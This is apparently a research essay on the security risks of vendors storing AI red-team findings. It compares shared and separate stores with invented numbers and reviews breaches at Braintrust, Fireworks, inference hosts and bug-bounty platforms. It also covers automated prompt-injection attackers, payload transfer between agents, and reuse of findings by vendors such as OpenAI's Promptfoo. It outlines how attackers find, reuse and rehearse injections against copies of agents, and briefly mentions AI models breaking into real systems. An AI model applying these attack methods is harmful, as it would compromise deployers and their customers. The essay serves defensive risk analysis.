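A thief would probably gain more from the retailer's tool list than from the log of any one conversation. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, all the attackers knew the tools and the prompt format, and attacks tuned without knowing the user's exact task did at least as well as attacks tuned for it. The agent's context usually holds the details of the task, and the injection only has to steer the model into using them.

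Credentials are the quickest finding to exploit, since a working key gets the thief into a system without tricking a model. A key to a test account full of invented orders is worth little, but a deployer who follows OWASP AI Exchange's advice to test with production permissions may expose a key that can issue real refunds. Stolen credentials are also the easiest loss to repair, because the retailer can revoke a key within minutes of hearing about the theft. But after a breach of a shared store, every customer has to hear about it and revoke its own keys, and the thief can concentrate on whoever is slowest.

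### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 customers each keep their findings in their own store, and each store has a 2% chance of being breached in a given year. Alternatively, all 200 share one store with a 1% chance. Separate stores would expose an average of 200 × 0.02 = 4 customers a year and the shared store 200 × 0.01 = 2, so the shared store is better by this measure.

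But the losses are spread across years very differently. With separate stores, at least one customer suffers a breach in about 98% of years, but more than a dozen almost never do in the same year. With the shared store, there is no breach in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year the thief gets all 200 customers' findings.

This matters if harm grows faster than the number of customers exposed. It might, because a thief with 200 sets of findings can pick the richest targets and compare payloads to see which methods work everywhere. The people who know how to fix such flaws would also have 200 customers asking for help at once. If harm equals the number of customers exposed, raised to the power 1.5, then exposing one customer causes 1 unit of harm and exposing 200 together causes about 2,828. That is about 14 times the harm of exposing the same 200 one at a time, in separate years.

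For the shared store, expected harm is 0.01 × 2,828, or about 28.3 a year. For separate stores, assuming breaches are independent, the calculation multiplies the chance of each possible number of breaches by the harm from that number, then adds up the results. For example, there is a 19.7% chance of exactly four breaches, and four breaches count as 4 × √4 = 8, so that case adds about 1.6. The total is about 8.7 a year. The shared store exposes half as many customers on average but causes more than three times the expected harm.

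The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Expected harm, separate stores | Expected harm, shared store |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 28.3 |
| Harm grows in proportion to the number exposed | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Each customer's own store has a 5% risk | 32.8 | 28.3 |
| The shared store has only a 0.3% risk | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| The shared store attracts more attackers, raising its risk to 3% | 8.7 | 84.9 |
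| The thief can exploit only 20 customers before the others protect themselves | 8.7 | 0.9 |

The exponent of 1.5 is a guess, and the comparison depends heavily on it. The shared store does worse at any exponent above about 1.2, so harm has to grow only a little faster than the number of customers for that to happen.

A specialist may well guard data better than its customers do, but in the example, halving the risk wouldn't be enough. The shared store's yearly risk would have to be about 0.3%, less than a sixth of the risk at each customer's own store. A vendor could manage that if its customers were careless. If their own stores had a 5% risk, a shared store with a 1% risk would be the better choice.

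But a vendor's risk can rise because a shared store gives attackers more reason to try. A break-in that takes months of skilled work makes little sense for one retailer's findings but much more for those of 200 companies. If the extra attention raised the shared store's risk to 3%, the store would expose an average of six customers a year, more than the separate stores do, and the expected harm would be almost ten times as great.

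The last row of the table is the most encouraging for vendors. If customers can revoke keys and add checks before the thief attacks them, far fewer than 200 may be harmed. The shared store is the better option as long as the thief can exploit fewer than about 90 customers. The vendor would have to notice the breach quickly and tell every customer at once for this to happen.

The example also overstates the difference between the two arrangements. Two hundred customers running the same on-premises software could all be breached through one bug, so their breaches wouldn't be independent. If a vendor gives each customer a separate deployment, a breach of the vendor might expose only a few of them.

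### When one leak reaches other customers

A more serious problem for separate storage is that attacks can transfer between customers. The example assumes that a breach at one customer exposes only that customer, but a payload stolen from the retailer might also work against another shop's agent. With separate stores, some customer suffers a breach nearly every year, so even a little transfer matters. If each breach exposed two further customers, expected harm from separate stores would rise from 8.7 to about 45, compared with 28.3 for the shared store. Expected harm would be equal at about 1.2 further customers per breach.

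Most measured transfer rates are far above that level. If a stolen payload worked against just 10% of the other 199 customers, one leak would expose about 20 of them. Taken at face value, this would settle the question in favour of the shared store.

However, a customer whose agent is vulnerable to a payload from someone else's findings is much better off than one whose own findings were stolen. The thief doesn't know that this customer is vulnerable, has none of its keys, and must adapt the payload to its tools. At a 10% transfer rate, separate stores are still safer if such indirect exposure does less than about 7.5% as much harm as direct exposure. I know of no measurement of that ratio. A theft from the shared store would also affect companies outside the 200, which the example leaves out.

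### What an attacker could find without stealing it

How much weight to give indirect exposure depends partly on what attackers could do without stealing the findings. Stealing a payload gains them little if they can easily find it themselves, and current AI tools make many attacks easy to find.

Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built an attacker from 16 AI agents that share notes and look at one another's best attempts. They tested it on 100 simulated tasks, with up to 320 attempts per task. In each, the attacker had to get a model to make a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request. With Gemini 4 Argon running the attacking agents, three open-weight models each resisted every attempt on only 1 of the 100 tasks. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust target, did so on 66. Live products should do better, because the researchers had turned off the filters that normally surround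 the Gemini models, and because a model may follow a harmless instruction more readily than an order to pay out money.

An attacker doesn't need Google's best model to rediscover vulnerabilities. When the attacking agents ran on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, and had 150 attempts per task, the older Gemini 3.6 Flash held out only about 11% of the time, while Gemini 4 Argon held out about 97% of the time. Rediscovery is therefore easy against weak models and still fairly hard against strong ones, which gives a thief another reason to value findings from well-defended agents.

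Attack skills also carry over between tasks. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), researchers trained attacker models only on tasks involving GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The attacks also succeeded on shopping and everyday tasks, including against models that weren't used in training. Someone with such an attacker model could presumably find a generic way into the retailer's agent without stealing any findings.

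Kurakin and colleagues also tested something close to a stolen collection by giving the attacker a library of methods that had worked on an older Gemini model. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target and 150 attempts per task, the library cut the target's resistance to a weaker attacker from 91% to 73%, but its resistance to the strongest attacker only from 35% to 34%. An old collection may therefore be most useful to less capable attackers.

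Another result in the same experiment suggests that fresh findings are more valuable. When the strongest attacker started with no library but recorded each success for use on later tasks, resistance fell to 5%. Those successes were recent and came from the same target model. A thief who took a vendor's latest findings against that model might start with a similar advantage. But the attacker in the experiment built its library without theft, so stealing one would mainly save time and attempts.

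Those attempts can be a real obstacle, because an automated attacker needs to see whether each one worked, and a shopper who uploads 150 strange receipts to the retailer's agent is likely to attract attention. The refund finding would give the thief the agent's system prompt and tool list, which generic skill at writing injections doesn't supply. The thief could then build a copy of the agent on the same model, practise there, and approach the real one with an attack that worked on the copy.

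Finding attacks by hand also seems to take uncommon skill or luck. In Uchibeke's replay, the 140 payments to unapproved recipients came from attacks written in 24 of 790 contest sessions, and one session accounted for 67 of those payments. AI attackers may make this skill more common.

The argument from transfer is weaker because the payloads most likely to work against other customers are generic ones, which are also the easiest for attackers to find without a theft. A theft mainly adds details specific to each customer, such as its tool list, unfixed weaknesses and keys, and most of these are useless against anyone else. If the example counted only the harm these details add, breaching a separate store would expose few other customers, and the result would move back towards 28.3 for the shared store and 8.7 for separate ones. The main exception is a new payload that beats a strong model,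 because it is hard to find and likely to transfer.

### What defenders learn from a shared store

Pooling also helps defenders, because a vendor may spot a pattern across 200 customers' findings that it could not see in one customer's. The retailer would see only one odd receipt, but a vendor that found the same hidden wording working against a bank, a travel agency and a clinic could infer that the weakness was probably in the model or in a common way of building agents.

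Contest organisers have already found patterns like this. Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks by the similarity of their text and found one cluster of 63 near-identical attacks, all written by a single contestant, that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a smaller contest with 1,433 winning attacks across 21 scenarios, where a substantial group shared forms of persuasion unrelated to the type of application. A company that looked only at attacks on shops would not see that the same forms appear in attacks on other applications.

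Pooling the data doesn't require publishing it. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full set to government institutes in Britain and the United States. The only attacks they released publicly were 95 on Qwen, none of which had transferred to a closed model. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), plans to use the data to improve its own security measurements, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The organisers also keep collecting attacks, which matters because old ones stop working. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds of the contest between the start of 2026 and August.

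A red-teaming vendor could do the same with its customers' findings, and the benefit might be large. In the original example, the shared store causes about 20 units more expected harm a year than separate stores. Pooling would offset this if it prevented that much harm across all attacks, including those by people who never stole anything. Pooling could prevent harm every year, whereas the breach happens on average once in a hundred years. But the vendor can spot a common attack by comparing payloads alone, so it does not need to keep customers' names, target addresses or access keys in the same place.

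## Have stores like these been broken into?

The value of that separation depends partly on how often attackers break into stores like these. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone stealing AI red-team findings from a hosted platform. But attackers have broken into an AI evaluation platform, several companies that host models, and databases of conventional software flaws. Some of these targets are much more like a red-teaming platform than others.

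### The breach at Braintrust

Braintrust runs a hosted platform on which companies evaluate and monitor their AI applications. Of these cases, its business is the most like that of a red-teaming platform, which also tests customers' AI systems and may hold the keys it needs to do so. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, intruders got into one of Braintrust's cloud accounts with Amazon Web Services (AWS). From there they could probably read the keys that customers had stored for calling AI models.

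Braintrust discovered the breach on 4 May 2026, after someone reported suspicious behaviour, and emailed customers the next day. It knew of at least one affected customer, and three more had reported suspicious jumps in their use of AI models, so the thieves had probably begun using models at customers' expense. SecurityWeek's report doesn't cover how the intruders got in or how long they had access. Braintrust said it had locked down the account, and it recommended that all customers replace their company-wide keys, according to the notice quoted in Security Affairs' *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*.

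These reports describe exposed keys and don't mention test results. Losing a model key would be expensive for the retailer, but it wouldn't automatically give the thief the refund finding. However, a thief with the right key might be able to read past responses if the customer, unlike Fluid Attacks, has left response storage on.

Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that Braintrust had probably stored keys belonging to Box, Cloudflare, Dropbox, Notion and Stripe, among others. One break-in could therefore give access to many companies' AI accounts, and each company had to replace its own keys. A red-teaming platform may also hold logins for the agents it tests.

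### Prompts stolen from model hosts

A platform that stores nothing still has to send its payloads to a model. In the retailer's test, the doctored receipt went to the agent's model 20 times and to the grader model another 20. A thief inside a company that hosts either model could copy the payload without accessing the platform vendor's systems.

Researchers at Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, found this kind of theft by planting bait. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that between July and November 2026 the researchers sent widely used AI services about two million prompts containing canary tokens, which are fake secrets that raise an alarm when someone uses them. Each prompt had a unique web address and a unique set of AWS keys to an empty account. If someone later tried a key, the researchers knew which prompt that person had read.

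The bait revealed breaches at three inference providers, companies that run models for others. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the three companies knew until the researchers told them. In the largest breach, the researchers had sent a couple of hundred keys to one provider during a few short windows in late October, and the thief took every request. The provider had rejected some of those requests before they reached a model, which indicates that the thief was copying traffic as it arrived.

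The thief tried some of the keys within hours, searched for stored files and passwords, and tried to create new users to keep access. One attacker seems to have compromised two of the providers at once, because secrets from both were in use on one rented server. On 1 November the same attacker used an AI-driven hacking tool to check which keys still worked.

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that some of the requests stolen at two of the three providers carried a zero-data-retention flag. The flag can't stop a thief from copying a request as it arrives, because the provider needs the full text to answer it. A provider could honor the flag and still have the prompt stolen, so a buyer has to ask separately how the host protects live traffic.

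Dragos doesn't name the three providers, and none of these reports mentions a red-teaming vendor among their customers. A vendor might well use such hosts, though, because an open-weight model on rented hardware is an obvious way to write attacks that commercial models refuse to write. The researchers think the thieves almost certainly copied real customers' requests along with the bait.

A thief could also recognise red-team material easily, because a grading request pairs an attack with the target's response. Automated testing repeats attacks, which gives the thief more chances to copy one. If someone copied a random 5% of the traffic at the company hosting the grader model, the chance of catching at least one of the retailer's 20 grading requests would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Each request contains the full document, but only six contain proof that the attack worked. The chance of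 catching at least one of those six would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace, where each request goes to the cheapest seller, some sellers turned on logging and collected what customers sent. The Hacker News describes one seller, on a home internet connection in France, trying passwords from two prompts by hand. One of the planted keys reached the marketplace through a separate routing service that forwarded some of its traffic there without telling customers. A platform vendor could therefore unknowingly leave a company that reads the payloads off its list of subprocessors.

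A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos doesn't name, opened the web addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero data retention. Twenty-four days after the researchers sent one prompt, somebody posted the address it contained in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the address, so whoever posted it was evidently reading a stored copy of the prompt.

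Opening such an address can have a more innocent explanation. MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, said in November that its security monitoring had extracted addresses from some forwarded requests and visited some of them, including addresses from zero-retention requests. It found no sign that other content had reached third parties, and has switched the mechanism off on the routes it has confirmed. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many providers, responded to the research by removing three providers and withdrawing zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the entry points for particular models. It reported no breach of its own systems.

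Dragos could detect a thief only if the thief used the bait. Someone who wanted attack text would have no reason to try an AWS key, and could read red-team traffic for months without being detected. Three breaches is therefore a minimum for the providers Dragos tested.

### Test data and traces taken through Fireworks

The Dragos thefts involved requests in transit, but attackers also took stored data from Fireworks AI, a model host with more than 10,000 customers. Fireworks discovered the first intrusion on 6 October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) attributes it to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. Later that month, attackers broke into a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and on 24 October they used that access to reach Fireworks.

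The first intrusion partly resembles the Braintrust breach. According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the company's bulletin, the attackers used internal credentials to reach secrets that a small number of customers had stored for evaluation jobs. The second intrusion exposed more, including billing records, parts of datasets and unfinished model weights. Fireworks reported no evidence that prompts or outputs had leaked from its inference service, which uses zero data retention by default.

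Nevertheless, one customer, the workplace software company Notion, lost transcripts of its users' AI chats, which it had used Fireworks to classify. The transcripts were probably in a stored dataset, which a zero-retention promise about live requests wouldn't cover. A red-teaming vendor that uploaded a batch of traces for grading could lose them the same way, even if it had chosen the host for its zero-retention policy.

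Notion's case also includes the closest thing to a known theft of AI test records. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), the data the company first learned about, on 2 November, included synthetic testing data for its AI product. Notion doesn't describe this data as containing attacks, and invented test cases for an ordinary feature would be of little use to a thief. But the incident shows that a breach at a vendor can expose a customer's test material as well as its live data.

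Notion disconnected from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted its data there on 4 November, but the attackers had already had access to it. On 6 November Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and two days later it confirmed which data. Notion contacted affected customers on 9 November, 16 days after the theft if the attackers took the transcripts on 24 October. The case for a shared store depends partly on customers being able to protect themselves quickly, and a 16-day delay would give a thief with a list of targets a long time to act.

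The breach at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, is the best evidence of what an attacker can do with stored traces. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area containing logs of coding agents at work, mostly from 2025. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, Fireworks exposed the key and an attacker used it to copy data. A few of the traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to redact. With these, the attacker got into other software that Cursor's staff used and found archived source code, support conversations and more credentials.

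On 29 October the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to put a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. Cursor's own monitoring detected the intrusion, but its account doesn't include the date of the original theft. Cursor last saw the attacker on 1 November, when it blocked the attempt.

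Fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers had credentials in the stolen traces, so redaction that works nearly all the time is not enough. A red-team trace may be riskier than an ordinary one because a successful attack can make the agent reveal a secret, which the trace then records. If the retailer's agent had printed a database password during testing, the password would be in the trace as proof that the attack worked.

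Uber's data leaked by a similar route. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data from a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. Uber's alerts never went off. Deployers who keep findings in their own cloud account but let the platform vendor log in could have the same problem, because an attacker using the vendor's login may look like the vendor.

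The attackers at Fireworks seem to have wanted access to models more than the customers' data. The Chinese summary describes their aim as stealing keys and reselling access on underground markets. This crime, known as LLMjacking, can cost a victim more than $100,000 in one day. Such thieves would probably search a store of red-team findings for keys first. They might still sell the payloads to someone else, but no such sale is publicly known.

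### Stores of conventional vulnerabilities

Like a red-teaming platform, HackerOne's bug-bounty platform keeps many customers' vulnerability reports in one place. In November 2019, a HackerOne analyst discussing a report with an outside researcher carelessly pasted in a command that contained the analyst's session cookie, the token that keeps a browser logged in. The cookie let the researcher open the analyst's account and read about several companies' unfixed flaws. The researcher told HackerOne, which ended the session within hours and paid a $20,000 reward. There is no known misuse of the reports.

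For about 11 weeks between April and June 2022, a HackerOne employee with access to incoming reports copied some of them and submitted the same flaws to the affected customers under another name, asking for payment. The scheme ended after a customer complained about a threatening message, and HackerOne identified the employee within a day. Storing each customer's reports separately would not have prevented this, because the employee's job required access to them. A red-teaming vendor whose staff verify severe findings has to give those staff similar access.

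Thieves have also taken records of flaws that companies found in their own products. F5 makes BIG-IP, which large organisations use to direct and protect network traffic. On 9 August 2025 the company detected intruders in the systems where its engineers develop BIG-IP and share technical knowledge. SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025) reports from F5's regulatory filing that the intruders took some source code and information about undisclosed flaws. Some files also contained details of how a small percentage of customers had set up the product. (F5 now sells AI red-teaming too, but nothing in these accounts suggests that the intruders took red-team customers' data.)

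F5 attributed the theft to a state and described the access as long-term, without giving a start date. Its advisory did not explain how the intruders got in, according to *F5 Breach* (Underhill, 2025). The company disclosed the theft on 15 October, 67 days after detecting it. It said it knew of no attacks using the stolen flaw details, and of no undisclosed flaws that were critical or let attackers run code remotely.

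F5 then tried to make the stolen information obsolete. *Threat Brief*, from Palo Alto Networks' threat-research arm, Unit 42, notes that F5 disclosed 45 vulnerabilities that quarter, up from six the quarter before. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered federal agencies to find their F5 products and install the updates. A red-teaming vendor couldn't respond this way, because the flaws are in its customers' agents. It could warn the retailer, but the retailer would have to fix the agent.

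In September 2015, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed that someone had broken into Bugzilla, its bug-tracking system, using a password that a privileged user had also used on another website. The earliest confirmed access was in September 2014, but there were signs that the break-in had begun as early as September 2013. The intruder read about 185 restricted entries, 53 of which described severe flaws. Mozilla believed that the intruder used one of those flaws to attack Firefox users through a Russian news site in the summer of 2015.

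Mozilla had already fixed 43 of the 53 severe flaws by the time the intruder read about them, so only ten were useful against an up-to-date browser. Fixing flaws quickly therefore removed most of the records' value. It would probably remove less from a store of red-team findings, because a payload can stay useful after a fix.

Intruders also broke into Microsoft's database of unfixed flaws in its own software in early 2013, according to five former employees who spoke to Reuters in 2017. Microsoft had acknowledged an intrusion at the time but hadn't mentioned the database. The former employees said that little more than a password protected it. Microsoft compared the flaws with later attacks on other organisations and concluded that those attackers could have obtained the information elsewhere, though some of the former employees thought the comparison had too little data to support that.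 The company fixed the flaws within months and tightened access to the database.

### What the cases can show about frequency

The cases span 13 years and very different companies, so counting them doesn't give a rate of break-ins. Their similarities are more useful. The table lists how each case came to light, where that is publicly known.

| Case | How it came to light | Time before discovery | Known use of the data |
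|---|---|---|---|
| Braintrust, 2026 | A report of suspicious behaviour | Not stated | Probable use of model keys |
| Three inference providers, 2026 | Bait planted by outside researchers | Months | Thieves tried the planted keys |
| Cursor's traces, 2026 | Cursor's monitoring, after the thief used what was in them | Not stated | Further break-ins and a tampered extension |
| HackerOne, 2019 | The researcher who got in reported it | Hours | None |
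| HackerOne, 2022 | A customer's complaint | About 11 weeks | Claims for rewards |
| F5, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated, but access was long-term | None known |
| Mozilla, 2015 | Not stated | About a year, perhaps two | An attack on Firefox users |
| Microsoft, 2013 | Not stated | Not stated | None established |

When it is known how a break-in was discovered, someone had usually done something conspicuous, such as trying a key or demanding a reward. A thief who copied red-team findings and practised against a private copy of the retailer's agent would not draw attention this way. Even a successful refund attack would be hard to trace to the vendor, since the attacker might have found the method independently. The known cases therefore probably underrepresent patient spies relative to criminals who draw attention to themselves.

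Some breaches also stay private after the company discovers them. F5 reported its theft in a filing with the US securities regulator, but a privately owned red-teaming vendor doesn't have the same duty to investors. Breach-notification laws mostly concern personal data, which the retailer's payload doesn't contain, so the vendor might have to tell only the customers named in its contracts. Testing companies can be reluctant to discuss other kinds of incident too. Irregular, whose faulty test set-up let AI models break into real systems, declined to say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

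The lack of known thefts is weak evidence that the risk is low, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 30 red-teaming platforms have each operated for two years, for a total of 60 platform-years. If each had a 3% risk of theft a year, the expected number of thefts would be 60 × 0.03 = 1.8, and the chance of having none would be e⁻¹·⁸, or about 17%. At a 0.3% risk, the chance of having none would be about 84%. If every theft became public, a record of no known thefts would therefore be about five times as likely at the lower risk. If only one theft in ten became public, the chance of no known thefts would be 84% at the higher risk and 98% at the lower, so the record would barely help distinguish the two. The choice between shared and separate stores in the earlier worked example depends on which of these rates is right.

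The evidence about model hosts is stronger, because Dragos went looking for thefts instead of waiting for companies to announce them. Three breaches in about four and a half months is a rate of eight a year. If each host had a 1% yearly risk, the figure the worked example used for a shared store, Dragos would have had to test about 800 hosts to find breaches at that rate. It probably tested far fewer, so their risk was probably higher than 1%. However, the autumn of 2026 may have been unusually bad. One attacker accounted for two of the three breaches, and *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes hackers harvesting AI access tokens in the same period. A red-teaming vendor may guard its own store better than these hosts guarded their traffic, but if it sends payloads to one of them, a breach at either company could expose its customers.

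## What does a vendor gain from holding the findings?

A vendor could reduce that exposure by deleting each finding once the customer has fixed the flaw. But an attack that beats a well-defended agent is hard to produce, and the vendor may want to reuse it in its own products.

### How a finding becomes an asset

The platform vendor could remove the retailer's name and tool names from the refund document, keep the method of hiding the text, and add it to its attack library, the collection of methods it uses to test customers. The next customer, perhaps a travel agency, would then get a test that includes an attack that has already worked against a live agent. A large library also helps with sales, since buyers can compare library sizes more easily than test quality.

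Findings can also improve the automated tester. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the strongest attacker gained far more from its own recent successes than from an old library. A vendor trying to improve its tester therefore has good reason to want fresh findings, which its customers' tests produce every day.

A model developer can also use successful attacks to make its own models more resistant. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI built an automated attacker to harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection, and that the attacker worked too well to release.

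Vendors can also use findings to improve filters, often called guardrails, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. F5, which had records of flaws stolen by intruders in 2025, claims to add over 10,000 attack techniques a month to its red-teaming product and to feed test results into its guardrail product. This can help the customer that supplied the result, because a filter can block the retailer's receipt while the retailer's engineers work on a lasting fix.

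In 2025, F5 announced that it was entering this business by buying a smaller company, CalypsoAI. In *F5 Acquires CalypsoAI*, Dickson and Trinidad (2025) of the market-research firm IDC list similar purchases by Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne, and conclude that red-teaming has become a feature of larger security platforms before it could develop into a market of its own. A vendor that also sells other security products has a reason to prefer some fixes over others. It earns more if the retailer responds to the refund finding by buying a filter than by adding a few lines of code to its refund tool, even though the code would enforce the return rule more reliably. I've seen no evidence that vendors skew their advice this way, but a buyer should check whether the vendor sells the fix it suggests.

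A vendor could also use findings to publish a ranking of models, which would attract attention and customers. Gray Swan, which sells red-teaming, has published comparisons of models, but based them on attacks from its public contests. A ranking based on customers' findings would be less reliable. If most of the retailers using one model check refunds in code and most of those using another don't, the first model will look stronger even if both are equally easy to fool.

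The source of the attacks in commercial libraries is hard to establish. F5 claims a monthly total but doesn't say where the attacks come from, so it is unclear whether customers' findings are included. The total is about 330 techniques a day, which suggests that software writes most of them or that F5 counts small variations separately. A vendor could reach that monthly total without customers' data, since Gray Swan's first contest produced about six times as many successful attacks in a month.

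Other vendors' descriptions leave similar gaps. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, Promptfoo's platform records each successful attack, analyses why it worked and refines the test. This could all happen within one customer's test, and the article doesn't establish whether the refinements carry over to other customers. Palo Alto Networks allows its threat researchers access to stored attacks, but that doesn't show that they copy those attacks into a shared library. HackerOne is more explicit, attributing its testing methods to its experts' research and denying that it builds them by reusing confidential data. Customers of the other vendors would have to settle whether their findings can be reused in the contract, where the definition of derived data may decide it.

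### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

The clearest conflict of interest arose on 9 March 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo. Companies use Promptfoo to test agents built on many developers' models, including models from OpenAI's rivals. According to The Next Web, Promptfoo's website listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users.

Suppose the retailer's support agent runs on Anthropic's Claude and the retailer uses Promptfoo's hosted grader. The refund document and Claude's response then go to servers that belong to OpenAI's group. OpenAI could train its own models to resist the attack, learn where a competitor is weak, or try to persuade the retailer to switch to its models. From the results of many customers, it could also infer which companies use rival models and what they use them for.

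Promptfoo is widely used, so this is more than a small concern. OpenAI said that more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, use it. The Next Web reports that only a little over 30 of those companies were running the paid enterprise platform in July 2025. Many of the others may use only the free program, which can also send payloads to Promptfoo.

OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's testing into Frontier, its platform for companies that build and run agents, and has promised to continue the open-source project. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo add that the tool will keep supporting a wide range of models and that their team will keep serving existing customers. They intend to integrate the core technology "within the model and infrastructure layers" at OpenAI. TechInformed reports that the companies gave no price, no closing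 date and no timetable for the new Frontier features.

Neither announcement includes a commitment to keep customers' test data away from the people who train or sell OpenAI's models. TinyFish, a technology company whose newsletter criticised the deal, argues that developers trusted Promptfoo because no model developer owned it. It objects that OpenAI has announced no "governance firewall" between the open-source project and its commercial product. That objection is partly about who decides what the tool tests. TinyFish also notes that the default grader runs on GPT-5, so an OpenAI model may be grading attacks on competitors' models.

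The open-source licence addresses some of these worries. Anyone can inspect the code that runs on a customer's machine, and a developer who suspected it was biased against Claude could check it or publish a corrected version. But the licence doesn't let outsiders see what the hosted servers do with a payload after grading it.

There appears to be no public evidence that OpenAI has used Promptfoo customers' findings to train models or win business. GPT-Red is weak evidence either way, because it shows that OpenAI values successful attacks but can also produce them itself. OpenAI has so far kept the promise that outsiders can check most easily. *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (Agent Security Index, 2026) reports that Promptfoo still had its permissive MIT licence in November and had published a new version on 25 October.

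One decision OpenAI has made since the announcement moves some data off its servers. Its older evaluation product kept results in an OpenAI dashboard, but under its guide for moving to Promptfoo, customers run tests and view the results on their own machines. This helps with ordinary evaluations more than with red-teaming, because many of Promptfoo's attacks still need models that Promptfoo hosts.

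The conflict is therefore real, but it hasn't been shown to cause harm. A written promise to keep OpenAI's model and sales teams from accessing customers' findings would remove much of the conflict, and OpenAI would give up little by making it if those teams don't use the findings anyway.

### The dispute over HackerOne's agents

A dispute at HackerOne shows how much the wording of such a promise can matter, although the reports involved came mostly from independent researchers looking for conventional software flaws, not from AI red-teaming. In February 2026 HackerOne launched a service that uses AI agents for penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a customer's systems. HackerOne's *Pentesting Must Evolve* advertised the agents as "trained and refined using proprietary exploit intelligence" drawn from years of testing.

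Researchers asked whether that intelligence included the reports they had submitted for rewards, which would mean they had helped build a product that might take their work. According to SC Media's *HackerOne clarifies AI training stance amid researcher concerns*, HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, denied that the company trained generative AI models on researchers' submissions or customers' confidential data, either internally or through third parties. Two competing platforms, Intigriti and Bugcrowd, also said they didn't train models on researchers' data.

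A written pledge followed in April, when Singh and Prins (2026) promised in *Responsible AI at HackerOne* that the company won't "train, fine-tune, or otherwise improve" generative or large language models with confidential customer or researcher data. They say HackerOne holds its model hosts to the same rule and requires them to retain nothing.

Sprague's denial was about models, but the original advertisement was about agents. An agent is a model plus its instructions, its tools and any information the surrounding software supplies, so a company can improve an agent without training the model inside it. By May, HackerOne's *Agentic PTaaS Reasoning and Context* had closed part of this gap by extending the pledge to "AI agents".

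The argument returned in August. tl;dr sec's *Hugging Face Technical Report, AWSHound, OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10* summarises a complaint by Joel Margolis, a bug-bounty researcher since 2017, that HackerOne had advertised a newer product, Continuous Testing, as trained on "12+ years of real-world vulnerability data" and the customer's earlier bounty findings. Margolis also objected that HackerOne's co-founders withdrew the claim only after researchers protested. The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?* reports similar wording on the page for another product, H1 Validation, but that page described the data as used to route and refine tests. That could mean training, or that the software looks up old results when deciding what to try.

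The CyberSec Guru concludes that HackerOne's technical documents support a more innocent explanation, in which experts turned years of experience into testing methods. That seems a fair reading of the documents. But HackerOne wrote both the documents and the advertisements, and outsiders can't inspect the agents to see which description is more accurate.

### Using a past report without training on it

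Training on a report changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the report can influence everything the model later produces. With retrieval, the software stores past reports, searches them for ones that resemble the current task, and copies the matches into the model's prompt. This doesn't change the weights, so the model retains nothing from the reports after it produces an answer.

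Suppose a red-teaming platform could retrieve findings from all its customers' tests. When the travel agency ordered a test, the software could search for earlier attacks that had worked against agents that read uploaded files. It would find the retailer's receipt and pass it to the attacker model, which could write a version disguised as a hotel invoice. The vendor could truthfully say that it had never trained a model on the retailer's data, even though it had used the retailer's payload to attack the travel agency's agent.

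HackerOne's assistant, Hai, uses retrieval, limited to reports that the person asking is allowed to see. According to HackerOne, the model calls a search tool and can search again if it needs more detail. HackerOne's *Hai Insight Agent* advertises the agent as a teammate who remembers every report. A later HackerOne page, *We’re Running Hai Insight Agent on Our Own Bug Bounty Program*, says the agent flags related reports "across programs". Under the permission rule, this should mean only programs that the user can already read, but the phrase could also describe a wider search.

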